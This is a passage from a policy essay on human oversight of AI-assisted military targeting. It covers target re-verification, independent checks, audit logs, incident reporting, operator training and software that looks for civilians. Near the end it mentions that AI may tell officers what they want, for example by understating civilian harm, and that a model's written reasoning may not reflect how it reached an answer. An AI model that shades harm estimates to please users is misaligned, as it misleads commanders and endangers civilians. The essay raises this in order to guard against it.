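Checking 10,000 entries a year at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one analyst's working year, plus the cost of images. Analysts can do this work in peacetime, when it delays no strikes. Commanders have a stronger objection in wartime, when cloud, jamming or a shortage of satellites may prevent a new look, and half the target list could expire in the week they most need it. They could let entries stay valid for longer when there are no civilians near the target. If they can't get a recent picture of a building on a city street, that is a reason to doubt the target.

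Busy staff might also renew the date without checking the evidence. Requiring them to attach an image or report newer than the last one would make that harder, although a new image can still show too little to identify a building.

### A check against separate evidence

Large planning staffs used to catch some errors because people with different expertise worked on the same plan. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this gave the old process built-in checks and balances, whereas AI's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. A force that replaces much of its staff with software has to deliberately restore those checks.

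The Beyer bill would require a check against a non-AI source, but its wording may not ensure that the check is independent. At Minab, a commander could arguably have met the requirement by finding that Maven's recommendation matched the outdated database, because people had filled in that database. The check needs evidence from a different source than the recommendation, whether or not AI produced that evidence. For a building, this could be a new satellite image that an analyst interprets before seeing the label on file.

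The Vincennes and Patriot accidents support the case for such checks. The checker would also need the power to halt a strike, because a commander under pressure may never read a comment.

Often there is no separate source. A force may have only one drone over a target and one intercepted call, and waiting for more could let a wanted commander escape. The amount of checking could therefore depend on who is at risk. Officers can identify an anti-aircraft gun when it fires, but a man's phone contacts don't confirm that he belongs to the militia software has linked him to, and his family may be in the house with him. If officers lose some militants because they insist on separate evidence for such houses, that is a real loss. They can judge it only if they also know how many wrong targets the check removed, so a force should count both. The five-year limit in the Beyer bill would give Congress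 a natural time to review those numbers.

### Records for later audit

Logs delay a strike very little because software can automatically record most of what matters: the evidence an analyst opened, its date, what the screen displayed, how long each person looked, who changed the file, and how many civilians the staff expected the strike to harm. Someone would add the result of the strike later. Kelly's bill would require records good enough to support a review after an attack, covering target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions.

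Good records allowed investigators to find the errors on the Vincennes and commanders to reduce civilian harm in Afghanistan. Without such records, a force may be unable to say even which of its strikes involved AI, as happened after the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

Kelly would also set up a central store of incidents, modelled on airlines' reporting systems, and operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal. The store would include cases where AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. Recording these cases is particularly useful for decision support, because reviewers often catch its errors before they do harm. If analysts reject 30 of 1,000 nominations because the buildings turn out to be homes, the Pentagon can learn about a fault in the software from those 30 cases before anyone dies.

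Officers who worry that every hesitation or mistake will end up in a disciplinary file may become too cautious or write notes mainly to protect themselves. Keeping safety reports separate from disciplinary inquiries would reduce that fear, but could make recklessness harder to punish. An enemy who obtained the logs could also learn how to hide, which justifies classifying them but not failing to keep them. Under Kelly's bill, Congress would receive classified briefings twice a year, so the public might learn little.

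Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to preserve the steps that a language model writes out as it reasons towards a recommendation, and to name one person as accountable for each attack that uses AI-generated targets. The written steps could help an investigator find a false assumption, but they may not match what actually produced the answer, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want suppliers to declare the limits of interpreting their models. The accountable person would have a strong reason to ask for more time, but holding that person accountable would be unfair without the power to refuse further targets.

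### Training

Kelly's bill would require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets and judge threats without the software. Its stated purpose is to let them keep fighting when the software fails or an enemy jams it. The same skills could help an operator notice when a working system makes a mistake. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want training for commanders and technical staff as well as operators.

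Officer cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but nobody has shown that training was the reason, and the Patriot crews' training had made them too trusting. A useful course would therefore include convincing but wrong recommendations, as well as correct ones that look odd, so that students do not learn to reject everything.

Kelly proposes retraining users whenever an update changes a system. After Palantir added its new data checks to Maven, for instance, users needed to know which databases the checks search and which errors they miss. Commanders may resist taking scarce analysts away from a war for classes, but a briefing on those two points could take less than an hour.

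### Software that looks for civilians

Most AI in targeting helps a force find things to attack. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski proposed also using the same kind of software to search for people who should not be attacked. This is one of the few measures that could reduce harm without lengthening the review, since the search can run while staff do other work.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which a target is about to move and the only weapon within reach has a larger blast than the one the staff had chosen. The software immediately re-estimates the harm to civilians, and the officers weigh it against the chance that the target escapes. Staff working by hand might have had to use the old estimate. They also warn that AI may produce the answers officers want, for example by understating civilian harm when a higher figure would complicate the mission. A force that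 uses AI to estimate harm should therefore compare the AI's forecasts with the deaths investigators later confirm.

False alarms are the main military objection. Suppose civilians have unexpectedly arrived near 100 of 1,000 targets, and the software detects 80 of those cases but also raises an alarm at 90 of the 900 targets where nothing has changed. Crews would get 170 alarms, more than half of them false. If each alarm delays a strike by ten minutes, the delays total about 28 hours, or an average of less than two minutes per target over the whole list. For most buildings, that delay is worth accepting for 80 chances to avoid killing someone. If the target is a launcher about to fire, waiting ten minutes could lead to more deaths than it prevents, so the crew would need authority to decide faster.

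The 20 cases the software misses are the harder problem. Cameras cannot see through a roof, and people sheltering in a basement may have no working phones. If the screen shows only "no civilians detected", staff may assume the building is empty. It should instead show when the software last checked the building, which parts the check covered, and which it did not.
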